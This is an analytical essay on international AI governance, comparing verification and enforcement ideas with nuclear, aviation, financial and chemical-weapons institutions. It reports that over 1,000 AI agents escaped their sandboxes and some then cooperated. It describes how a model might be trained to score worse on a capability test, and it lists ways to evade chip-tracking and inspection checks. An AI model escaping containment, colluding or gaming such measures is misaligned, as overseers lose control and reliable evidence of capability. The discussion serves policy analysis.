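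Smugglers' success in evading American export controls doesn't prove that a treaty with a shared chip register would fail, because other governments have no general duty to help enforce those controls. But chips already smuggled would make the register inaccurate from the start. Inspectors would have to find these deliberately hidden chips or accept an unknown number outside the system.

A larger problem is that the dangerous quantity of compute keeps changing. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium is 8 kg, and its critics dispute that figure only by a factor of about two. PRCP (2024), a policy brief from Prague, points out that a "significant quantity" of compute will always change because it depends on improvements in algorithms. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also describes how better software lets a developer reach a given capability with less compute.

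Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 30,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 after one year, about 3,300 after two and about 1,100 after three. By then, a treaty that applied only to clusters of several thousand chips or more would no longer cover it. Faster chips would reduce the number of chips needed even further.

Baker and colleagues accept that it is probably impossible to stop violations indefinitely at any fixed level of compute or capability. They propose that inspectors instead monitor the most advanced AI development, so that governments understand each new capability and can prepare defences before it spreads. If preparing defences took too long, states could gain time by limiting chip production and perhaps also experiments on new algorithms, though this would be costly.

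Inspectors would also face the problem that AI models, unlike plutonium, can be copied. A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, and someone with a copy can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. A government that counted chips could therefore learn who is able to train the next frontier model, but very little about who already has a copy of the last one.

### Measuring danger

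Uranium enriched to 60 per cent is closer to weapons grade than uranium enriched to 5 per cent, and every laboratory will agree on the percentage. A computing threshold is a much poorer guide to danger, because it is based on the computing used to train a model rather than on what the model can do.

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that companies and governments could limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, but they didn't explain how to measure that growth. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman returned to the idea, proposing that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

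Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives every possible next word a probability. (Models actually work with fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.) If *p* is the probability it gave to each word that really came next, the perplexity over *N* words is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

If a passage has four words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's score is 4. On average, its uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model would have a lower score.

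Anyone with access to the model's probabilities and a suitable text can do this calculation, and nobody has to keep writing harder exam questions. Ordinary tests soon become too easy. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 per cent without cheating.

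Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with others on a measure, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep adding dangerous skills. Unlike a uranium sample, which can't be trained to look less enriched, a model might also be trained to predict the test passages slightly worse, so a company could cheat to stay under the limit.

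Kaplan's objections seem strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only measure. They weaken the plan to agree on limits in advance less, and because Anthropic decided to publish its figures, two rivals are now at least discussing the same number.

An index that combines many tests would be harder to game. On Epoch AI's index, frontier models improve by about 0.6 units a year on average, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But a unit on the index has no fixed relation to harm. The next 0.6 units might bring better tax advice or the ability to design a virus.

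Specific tests for specific dangers may suit inspectors better. An example rule from Baker and colleagues would require developers to test how much a frontier model increases access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale deployment. They warn that a technical rule may still miss its purpose. Where a precise rule is impossible, they suggest cautious thresholds that governments review regularly.

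Governments also disagree about whether the danger from AI exists, whereas Hiroshima showed what a nuclear weapon could do. In June 2023 Afina and Lewis saw "no hard scientific evidence" that AI posed an existential and catastrophic risk, and thought such fears distracted from harms to minorities and people in developing countries.

WVIA's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, exploited a software flaw to escape the closed environments meant to isolate them, and that some then worked together. The incident involved a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Jack Clark of Anthropic called such events "warning shots". They establish that systems can get out of their developers' control, but an inspector couldn't use them to estimate how likely a catastrophe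 is.

### Catching a secret training run

In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. It said a real pause would require several major developers in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules everyone could verify. It compared the problem to nuclear arms control but thought it harder, because training is far easier to hide than a missile silo and the temptation to continue secretly would be enormous (Channels TV, carrying an AFP report). Rivals and White House officials accused Anthropic of exaggerating the risks to slow competitors.

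A large data centre is hard to hide. If each chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts and give off the same amount of heat, which satellites can detect. But a cluster of 5,000 chips needs only 7.5 megawatts, no more than many factories use. Even a data centre whose location is known looks much the same from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Anthropic's comparison therefore holds for the activity inside a data centre, but only partly for the building itself.

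Baker and colleagues took a framework that the IAEA uses and adapted it to AI. If a company declared 50,000 chips and one training run, inspectors would need to establish that the run happened as described, that the resulting model passes the required tests, that the chips ran no other large job, and that the company has no other large cluster. A company that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so one poor check would make the whole system poor.

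There are known ways to evade all the main verification methods. Wasil and colleagues list ten methods and give an example of how to evade each. Baker and colleagues group their methods into six layers.

| Method | What it could reveal | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and location tracking | Chips that leave declared sites | Altered hardware, faked locations, older chips without trackers |
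| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared chips, tampering, training records | Hidden equipment, false logs, refusal of entry |
| On-chip reporting | What each chip has been running | Altered chip software, untrustworthy suppliers |
| Network taps and power sensors | Work that doesn't match the declaration | Unsolved technical problems, measurement error |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Any violation that employees know about | Few people involved, loyalty, fear |
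| Satellites, energy data, customs and bank records | Hidden sites and large purchases | Underground sites, shell companies, home-made chips |

#### Registers and inspections

Under a chip register, every powerful chip would have a unique number, and its owner would have to report where it was. Inspectors could visit a data centre and check the chips' numbers against the register, much as the IAEA counts fuel assemblies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because finding rogue data centres looks difficult. A change to their built-in software could let some chips report their own location, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats this only as a supplement to other evidence.

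Inspection visits have good precedents. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 on-site inspections each a year to count, for example, the warheads on missiles. Inspectors under the chemical-weapons treaty can visit at short notice when one state suspects another of cheating. Wasil and colleagues suggest using either kind of inspection at data centres, or keeping staff there permanently.

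An inspector who counts chips learns little about how they have been used. Finding that out would probably require the chips to keep activity logs. Reading the logs could expose a company's most valuable secrets, and copying a model's weights would give the inspector the product itself.

#### Chips that report on themselves

A chip feature called Confidential Computing might solve the secrecy problem. The company and the inspectors each supply encrypted data, and the chip runs only a program that both have approved and outputs only a result such as "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that current versions can be hacked. The inspecting state would also have to trust whoever designed and made the chip, and China and the United States might not trust each other's chips.

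Wasil and colleagues cite Nvidia's Light Hash Rate graphics chips as the closest precedent for chips that report misuse. These chips slowed down when they detected that they were being used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The precedent is not encouraging, because Nvidia accidentally released software in 2021 that removed the restriction on one model, and miners later got around it on others. A government that wanted a secret AI model would have far more money and skill than the miners had.

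Devices outside the chips could be easier to trust, and engineers could add some of them to existing equipment. Power sensors, for example, would show whether a data centre had done more work than it declared. But a small percentage error at a large site can hide a lot of activity, a problem IAEA inspectors also have at large plutonium plants. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, an error of 1 per cent equals the work of 1,000 chips, which is too few to train a frontier model quickly but enough to run copies of one.

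#### People who talk

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. American securities law gives a successful informant between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties. In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' money, and three whistleblowers received $83 million. A data centre needs researchers, operators, hardware suppliers and cooling technicians, so many people could notice something wrong. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also argues that states would sign a strict treaty only if worry about AI were widespread, in which case some insiders would probably speak up.

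The case for relying on employees to report cheating is most convincing for a company in an open country. A government that is cheating can choose loyal staff, keep the project small and punish anyone who contacts the inspectors. Regular interviews would let employees talk without having to approach the inspectors first, but the interviews' value would depend on how well the employees could lie.

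#### How much time inspectors would have

A frontier training run usually lasts several months, so monthly checks could in principle catch one before it finished. The IAEA has less time with separated plutonium, which a well-prepared state could turn into bomb parts in less than a month. This advantage disappears after training, because a thief could copy the weights long before the next check. The power needed to run a few copies could also be too small for sensors to detect.

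Baker had been fairly optimistic in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). According to Hatz's summary of the argument, states could make the difficulties of verification about as manageable as those they overcame with nuclear weapons if they focused on chips and developed the methods in advance. The later paper finds a plausible answer to every problem the researchers identified, but concludes that the chip-based and sensor-based layers can probably be circumvented until engineers make substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that it may be very hard to build checks that withstand an opponent with its own highly capable AI.

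There is no reliable way to detect violations yet. Monitoring through whistleblowers, interviews, satellites and customs records could start soon and might catch a large and careless violation. The first nuclear arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites and other remote monitoring, without on-site inspections.

### What other states would get

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered states peaceful nuclear technology in return for a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Most states have no realistic prospect of training a frontier AI model, so they would lose little by promising not to train one, and the leading states have little reason to offer them anything in return.

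Some states would have more bargaining power than others. Baker and colleagues note that any country with large numbers of AI chips could misuse them or rent them to someone breaking the treaty, so a treaty would need all such countries to join. A state with cheap electricity and many data centres could therefore demand a lot in return for joining, while a poor country with no data centres would depend on the generosity of the leading AI states.

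Hatz describes two plans that offer something in return. The first, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", takes its name from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and restrict chips and other essential supplies to states that stayed out. The second, "NPT+", would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, with rules on its use and arrangements to share what it produces.

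Critics answer that a club of rich states that controlled the chip supply could deepen the inequality that poorer countries already resent in the nuclear system. Boudreaux, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, thinks the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. An AI treaty that froze the current ranking of companies would face the same objection.

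The benefits would also have to be better than what countries can get without a treaty. Unlike reactors, open-weight models are free for any country to download, and the best of them are only some months behind the leading closed models. Access to a chatbot would therefore be a poor offer. It would be better to offer guaranteed access to the newest models, computing power to run them, and help defending against AI-enabled attacks.

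An AI inspectorate could improve on the nuclear bargain by checking that the leading states keep their side of it. If a health ministry in Kenya had a treaty right to use a company's best model, for example, it would have trouble knowing whether the company was secretly supplying a cheaper one. Baker and colleagues say verification could test, among other things, whether the answers come from the promised model and whether that model outperforms the developer's others.

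The nuclear powers' exemption from compulsory inspection would not work for AI, because most of the danger from frontier AI would come from models made in the leading states. If those states were exempt, inspectors could spend their time in countries with little to inspect.

### Peaceful and dangerous uses

The same machines can make reactor fuel and bomb material, but most power stations use uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, far below weapons grade.

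The same AI model may help a researcher design a vaccine and help somebody else design a pathogen. The AI Frontiers article argues that AI, as a general-purpose technology, differs so fundamentally from nuclear technology that comparing the two inflates hopes of controlling who gets the models and puts too much emphasis on weapons at the expense of economic progress. Afina and Lewis call AI "the very opposite of nuclear weapons" in this respect, because companies increasingly design it for everybody to use. Guterres told the Security Council in November that the line between civilian and military technology was blurring.

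One reply is to regulate only large projects. OpenAI's 2023 proposal would leave small projects alone, and Baker and colleagues' methods are for work that uses thousands of chips for months. This would spare universities and start-ups, but the largest models also have the most valuable peaceful uses. Inspectors therefore could not treat a large model as a violation in itself, as they would treat weapons-grade uranium in a country that had promised not to make any. They would have to check whether the developer had done the required tests and applied the required protections.

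Another reply is to restrict particular ingredients. A treaty might ban certain biological data from training, for instance, and inspectors could then search a declared dataset for it. Hatz also reports Hickey's suggestion, drawn from a Cold War missile treaty, that engineers make permitted and forbidden AI systems easier to tell apart. Both ideas would work best for specialised systems, because a model trained on most of the world's published science may contain a good deal of information about pathogens even if its training data included no banned files.

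The comparison is weakest on telling peaceful from dangerous use. An agency that couldn't do this would have to judge AI models one by one, much as drug regulators judge medicines, and Afina and Lewis prefer the US Food and Drug Administration as a template for overseeing AI products.

### Inspection without the rest of the system

Defenders of the comparison often have a narrower purpose than their critics assume. RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), a commentary from Singapore, concedes that nuclear technology and AI differ, but recommends the nuclear record for its lessons on balancing control with peaceful use. Hatz argues that comparisons are useful even where they fail, because they can show that a policy that worked for uranium won't work for software.

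Several of the IAEA's methods carry over to AI. Owners of large clusters could declare them, and inspectors could check the declarations against counts, seals and records. Inspectors could report what they found and leave punishment to governments, as Baker and colleagues assume. Iraq's secret programme also shows why inspectors should have access beyond declared sites from the start, rather than only after a scandal, as happened with the IAEA. The IAEA's fixed thresholds, trace sampling and exemption for the most powerful states do not suit AI.

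For the United States and China, arms control between the Cold War powers may be a closer precedent than the IAEA. Washington and Moscow had the most dangerous weapons and checked each other directly, without an international agency. Clark made this comparison in September when he argued that America could try to stay ahead of China and still talk to it about shared risks. He also said that "we don't have a third party" to validate the information that companies like his report. An independent inspectorate could fill that gap even without the power to punish.

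Speed is a more practical objection. An article excerpted by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) called it "likely a pipe dream" to build such an institution fast enough to match AI's progress. Almost four years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the IAEA's founding. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds a year, as in the earlier illustration, it would drop about fiftyfold in that time, and a threshold that negotiators chose at the start would be useless by the end.

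Chatham House (2026) now thinks that the political economy of AI makes international coordination "close to impossible", and advises states and companies to prepare for a crisis that might change this. Nuclear history offers some support for the idea that a crisis could do so. Hatz notes that proposals for international control that would normally have seemed naive got a serious hearing between 1944 and 1951, although they failed. Baker and colleagues want research funding, pilot projects and attempts to break the inspection equipment now, so that governments that suddenly wanted inspections would have tested tools to choose from.

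## Other international bodies offered as models

The IAEA sends its own inspectors into nuclear plants. Most other international regulators check whether a government is properly regulating its companies, such as airlines or banks, but never inspect the companies themselves. Other governments or banks then make it expensive for a country to fall short.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, judged that the search for a single institution to govern AI had faded less than a year after OpenAI's leaders proposed an IAEA for superintelligence. By then, researchers had suggested many other models. Maas and Villalobos catalogued seven types of institution in 2023, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Several proposals that Hatz reviewed would combine functions from different bodies, so it is useful to know what each body does well.

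### Civil aviation: auditing the state

When delegates from more than 50 nations met in Chicago in late 1944, the United States wanted open competition in the air and Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. Pablo Angulo Troconis and Claire Melamed recount in [Re]Group's *Look to the Skies* that governments never really settled this dispute and left landing rights to deals between pairs of countries. Meanwhile, the technical committees agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. Angulo Troconis and Melamed suggest that AI could follow the same pattern, with common safety rules in one forum and arguments over chip exports in another.

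The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has 193 member states. It writes safety standards, audits each state's system for overseeing aviation, and publishes the results. It can't ground aircraft, but member states can refuse them entry.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own checks on whether countries, rather than individual airlines, can meet ICAO standards (FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*). The checks cover eight areas, including aviation law, staff training, licensing and how the authority resolves safety concerns. If a country fails, the FAA can restrict all its airlines. After Costa Rica failed in 2019, its airlines could keep their existing US routes but not open new ones, according to Flight Safety Foundation. In April 2025 the countries below standard included Bangladesh and six Eastern Caribbean states that share one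 authority (*IASA Program* (2025)).

The FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022) cites the 90 per cent of rated countries that met the standards as evidence of success. That figure doesn't show how many would have improved without American pressure. Still, an airline that wants to grow in the United States has a reason to lobby its own government for better regulators.

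The International Maritime Organization audits states, and ports can detain or turn away ships from states that fall short.

Aviation also has a useful system for learning from mistakes, in which pilots and airlines report near misses without fear that a court will use the reports against them. Regulators still punish gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. Angulo Troconis and Melamed think such protection could persuade AI companies to disclose failures early. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, adds that aviation accepts some failures but invests heavily in learning from each one. The protection would suit honest testing mistakes better than decisions to release a model despite a known danger.

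### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) turns the aviation model into a detailed plan. Governments would create an International AI Organization to certify countries, not companies. To earn a certificate, a country would have to adopt the agreed safety rules and show that its regulators could enforce them.

Members would then refuse to import goods whose supply chains included any AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to such countries. The report cites a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

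A country that punishes another for breaking an agreement usually loses trade or goodwill, so each government prefers to let others do it. Trager and colleagues propose making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that kept buying from an uncertified neighbour could lose its own certificate. Governments would then enforce the rules unless they cooperated to avoid it. But if a very large market left, others might follow, and the scheme could weaken or collapse.

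As an example of the domestic rules, Trager and colleagues suggest licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, for AI companies above a certain level of compute, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The model threshold is a tenth of the main one in the US ban on certain investments in Chinese AI, and they expect their threshold to need regular adjustment. Data-centre operators would have to refuse unlicensed customers and report anyone training a frontier model.

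National regulators would deal with the companies, so a state with leading AI companies would not have to let foreign inspectors see those companies' secrets. A small country without such regulators could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

The comparison with aviation is weakest on border control. An airport can turn away an aircraft, but a model can reach its users over the internet. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products. A government could stop its own ministries and large companies from buying an uncertified model, but it would struggle to discover that a foreign factory had used one to design a car part.

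Aviation also benefits from a common interest among the great powers, because none of them gains from crashes. They compete over AI, though, and Trager and colleagues warn that some might use monitoring to learn what rivals' companies can do. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also argues against copying the aviation and shipping bodies directly, because AI systems can act autonomously, change over time and spread across many industries.

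Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr would apply conditions directly to companies. Under their plan, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), middle powers (influential states without the leading AI companies) would open their combined markets only to developers that accept testing before release and independent audits. These states would not have to judge another country's regulators, but each developer would have to value access to their markets more than the freedom to skip the tests.

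### Money laundering: a list instead of a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards for combating money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has no treaty and sends no inspectors into banks.

The FATF assesses whether a country has suitable laws and uses 11 outcomes to judge whether they work. A country with serious weaknesses goes on a "grey list" and commits to an action plan with deadlines. Countries with the most serious weaknesses go on a blacklist, and members must apply extra checks to transactions involving them. According to FATF (2026), Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq joined the grey list in June 2026, while Algeria and Namibia came off it after successful on-site visits. Nigeria, South Africa, Mozambique and Burkina Faso had left it in October 2025 after completing their plans (FATF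 (2025)).

Banks impose most of the punishment on listed countries. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can be fined billions of dollars and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollar payments, so many banks stop doing business with those countries.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold, estimated how grey-listing affects investment. Countries with weak controls may lose investment for other reasons, such as political instability, so simply comparing them with other countries would be misleading. Kida and Paetzold instead used a machine-learning method designed to estimate causal effects, and found that grey-listing causes a "large and statistically significant reduction in capital inflows".

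*Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a study from the Inter-American Development Bank, estimates that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP after the FATF lists a country. A second method, which uses the exact timing of the FATF's announcements, gave a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The agreement between the two methods makes it more likely that the listing itself drives investors away. Outflows changed less, and the evidence on them is weaker.

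### Trager's proposal for an AI standards body

Robert Trager now gives the FATF a larger role in the plan. In a *Foreign Affairs* article of 3 December 2026, he proposes that governments found an AI standards body through a summit or ministerial declaration. He thinks they could build it within months (Trager, 2026).

The standards might prohibit models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure. Countries would have to make their companies accept monitoring and outside safety evaluations. They would also have to ensure that AI systems develop their successors only under strict supervision and that people can stop the process. The body would certify countries that meet the standards and publicly identify those that don't.

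Members could stop importing AI services that depend on poorly regulated countries and stop exporting what those countries need to build AI. Trager's examples of such exports are Dutch lithography machines, German optical equipment, South Korean memory, and chip-making materials from Japan and Taiwan. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site that summarised the article, reports that compliant countries would get better access to advanced models, computing power and trade deals.

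Companies that rent out computing power would look for violations and report them, as banks do in the FATF's system. If every member imposed this duty, a provider that reported a customer would worry less about losing business to a lenient rival. Over time, members could add a global register of computing power.

This plan has a big advantage over a treaty because governments could start without waiting for ratification. But the FATF took years to become powerful. It published its first blacklist in 2000, 11 years after the G7 created it. ICAO, founded in the 1940s, made its safety audits of states compulsory only in 1999. An AI body might likewise be set up by next summer but take years to change anyone's behaviour.

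Trager argues that nobody would need to send inspectors to California, because anyone can check whether American law requires companies to report AI incidents. But reading a law doesn't show whether officials enforce it, so the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) also measures outcomes. An AI body would need evidence from inside companies and regulators to measure outcomes too.

The comparison with banks is also imperfect, because a bank usually reports on somebody else's money, while Google and Microsoft train models in their own data centres and would have to report on themselves. The FATF also depends heavily on the dollar and on American fines. An AI body that the United States hadn't joined would depend on Dutch, Japanese or South Korean companies giving up sales.

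Trager concedes, according to Actualno, that without chip tracking and on-site inspections the body could not offer the kind of assurance that nuclear safeguards provide or stop secret state programmes. That is a reasonable limit for a first step. A listing could also lead suppliers to cut off a poor country because its parliament hadn't passed an AI law. Its hospitals might then lose useful software while the most dangerous models remained in other countries.

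### Voluntary bank rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, founded in 1974, brings together central banks and bank supervisors. Its rules have no legal force until members put them into national law or regulation. The best-known rule requires a bank's capital, mainly its shareholders' money, to equal at least 8 per cent of its assets, adjusted for risk. A bank with $50 billion in loans that count at full weight therefore needs at least $4 billion in capital to absorb losses.

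Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary on the AI companies' proposal for common standards, uses the Basel rules and the FATF as precedents. Its argument is that standards of this kind are not voluntary in practice, since national regulators enforce one and financial markets the other. (The commentary dates the Basel Committee to the aftermath of the 2008 crisis, but only its third set of rules, Basel III, comes from then.)

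Enforcement has been uneven, however. Members finished Basel III in 2017 and meant to apply the last parts from 2022. Britain later postponed its start to 2027, and American regulators spent years arguing with banks over their version.

Gabriela Ramos, a former chief of staff at the OECD, writes in IPS Journal that the committee works because its members' officials have roughly the same mandate and responsibilities. Few countries have an AI ministry, and she says those ministries can't investigate or punish companies. A meeting on AI might therefore bring together a security official, a trade minister and a science adviser, none of whom could carry out the group's decisions at home.

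In *BRICS Summit is a moment for India*, Sunil Mehta, a former chairman of several Indian banks, and Richa Roy, a lawyer, propose an International Institute for Regulatory Development to build part of the missing expertise. They first suggested it during India's 2023 presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, as a body under the G20 and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities. They revived the idea before the BRICS summit of September 2026.

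The institute would study how risks from AI, finance and climate change spread, keep a record of regulations that have worked, and write standards suited to emerging economies. It would pass those standards to the Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee. India would host it, and public, private and multilateral sources would fund it. BRICS would help start it but wouldn't own it, and G20 and OECD countries could join. Mehta and Roy wanted the summit to appoint a working group that would bring a charter to the 2027 summit.

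There is a good case that rules written around North Atlantic banks and AI companies may suit India badly. But the institute could not make anyone follow its standards. It could influence AI companies only if other bodies adopted its work, and the financial bodies it would advise have no authority over AI developers.

### The minimum tax

The OECD's 2021 agreement on a 15 per cent minimum tax has a more forceful mechanism. It applies to company groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a group makes a $100 million profit in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent, that country collects $5 million and the group's home country may collect another $10 million to bring the total to 15 per cent. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the group operates may collect it instead. (The actual rules exempt part of the profit where a group has staff and buildings.) A group therefore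 gains little by moving profits to a tax haven, even if the haven never signs the agreement.

After President Trump withdrew the United States from the global minimum tax agreement in January 2025, Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that used the agreement to tax American companies on profits earned in other countries. In June 2025 the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from these charges, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. Many countries still apply the minimum tax to other companies, so Ramos's claim that the whole effort unravelled is too strong, but the exemption covers most of the world's largest technology companies.

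### Whether a benefit test could follow the money

The minimum tax could be a model for stopping investors from avoiding one country's public-benefit test by funding the same project in another. An investor's home country would apply the test to investments abroad, as the United States already does for security with its outbound investment rule. If the home country had no test, another country where the investor does business could charge a levy on the investment, which would reduce the gain from moving the money.

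Public-benefit tests are harder to compare than tax rates, which are numbers. Accountants can dispute a company's profit, but once they agree on it they can calculate the missing tax. Nobody can calculate a missing public benefit this way, so governments would have to recognise one another's tests as good enough, even if one counted jobs and another counted cheaper health care.

The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention handles a similar problem through "functional equivalence", which Ramos recommends for AI. Countries may write different laws as long as the laws produce comparable results. Assessors report on each country, and the members approve the report by consensus minus one, so a single government can't block criticism of itself. This approach could work for a narrow test, such as whether a data centre pays its full grid costs. Comparing two countries' judgements about whether a model is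 good for society would be much harder.

A FATF-style list would put pressure on countries without a benefit test, and the two studies of grey-listing suggest that such a list can affect capital flows. But most governments agree that money laundering is a crime, and there is no similar agreement that investors should have to prove a benefit. The United States, where most AI investment takes place, would be the country most likely to refuse. Banks that need dollars could not easily treat it as a high-risk country.

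Bank rules could at least make doubtful projects more expensive. A $1 billion loan at full risk weight requires $80 million of capital. If supervisors raised the weight by half for loans without a proven public benefit, the bank would need $120 million. If shareholders' money costs the bank 10 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the extra $40 million would add $4 million a year, or 0.4 per cent of the loan. The high yields on CoreWeave's debt suggest that this increase would make little difference to an AI company. The rule would also misuse risk weights, which are meant to reflect how safe a loan is, because a project with no public benefit can still repay its loan.

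Of these mechanisms, the tax model is best suited to following capital, but the United States, which has the most AI capital, has already won an exemption from it.

### Climate science and shared laboratories

Hundreds of scientists review published studies for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which does no research of its own. Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it awkward for a government to reject a finding its own delegates accepted. The process is slow, however, and the panel's sixth assessment ran from 2015 to 2023.

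*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI to build expert consensus in this way. The UN's scientific panel on AI now does much of that job and reports every year, which suits AI better. But the panel depends on what AI companies choose to share, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere for themselves.

GZERO Media's *Making rules for AI … before it's too late* pairs an IPCC-like panel with two other arrangements, because scientific advice alone won't restrain a company or a state. One would use monitoring methods from arms control to prevent a race between countries such as the United States and China. The other, a Geotechnology Stability Board, would be modelled on financial authorities.

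European states founded CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954, pooling money to build machines that few of them could afford alone. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Ho and colleagues suggested a similar AI Safety Project that would bring leading researchers together to work on safety. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, backed a "CERN for AI" that Euractiv priced at €100 billion, according to a report cited in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

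Even €100 billion is less than a sixth of what five American companies will spend on buildings and equipment this year. Sharing results would probably be a bigger obstacle than money, though. CERN's members could share everything because new particles had no commercial or military use. A leading AI model is valuable to companies and spies, and a rule requiring publication could spread the dangerous abilities the laboratory was meant to study. A joint laboratory would be more useful for research on safety and testing methods, because governments would want everyone to have the results. It would have no authority over models built elsewhere.

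### Chemical weapons and inspections on demand

Chemical weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, resemble AI in that their ingredients are common in private industry. Chlorine, for example, is used to treat drinking water but has also been used to kill soldiers. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, therefore bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, with extra controls on the most dangerous. It applies equally to the United States, Russia and every other member. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects declared sites, including commercial plants.

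The strongest tool of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state can't refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state may protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment or letting inspectors into only a random selection of rooms.

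No state has ever demanded such an inspection. Governments have probably held back because an accusation can expose their intelligence sources, provoke a counter-accusation, and embarrass them if inspectors find nothing. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure that.

Wasil and colleagues suggested visits of this kind for data centres. The rules for protecting secrets would be worth copying, but the timetable would be too slow. The accused state can keep inspectors out of the site for up to four and a half days after they arrive in the country. Chemicals tend to leave traces, but an operator could copy a model elsewhere and delete the training records in much less time. An AI treaty would need faster access, or records that the operator couldn't change.

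The chemical-weapons system also depends on governments to act on what inspectors find. *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls IAEA and OPCW verification indispensable but notes that enforcement is difficult when geopolitical tensions are high. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and surrendered a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. Investigators later blamed its forces for further chemical attacks. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, while Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council.

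### How quickly governments could build one

Ramos, who also represented the OECD at the G20, thinks governments spend too long looking for the perfect institution. She cites the FATF and the International Energy Agency to show that governments can move fast. In each case, she argues, they began with the problem and what a new body had to do. For AI, she would start with the body's tasks and then give it the expertise and budget to carry them out. She wants the institution in the September statement to have an independent technical body, compulsory registers of risks and an emergency mechanism. She also wants evaluations to cover AI's effects on people.

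The energy agency supports her claim about speed. It opened in November 1974, 13 months after Arab producers imposed their oil embargo, and its members promised to hold emergency oil stocks. But the founders were mostly oil importers with the same problem, and they didn't need the exporters' consent. An AI body would have to restrain the countries that produce the technology, whose interests differ from those of the countries that only use it. The agency may be a better model for a quick agreement among countries that use AI, covering things they control themselves, such as incident reports, shared testing and help during an emergency.

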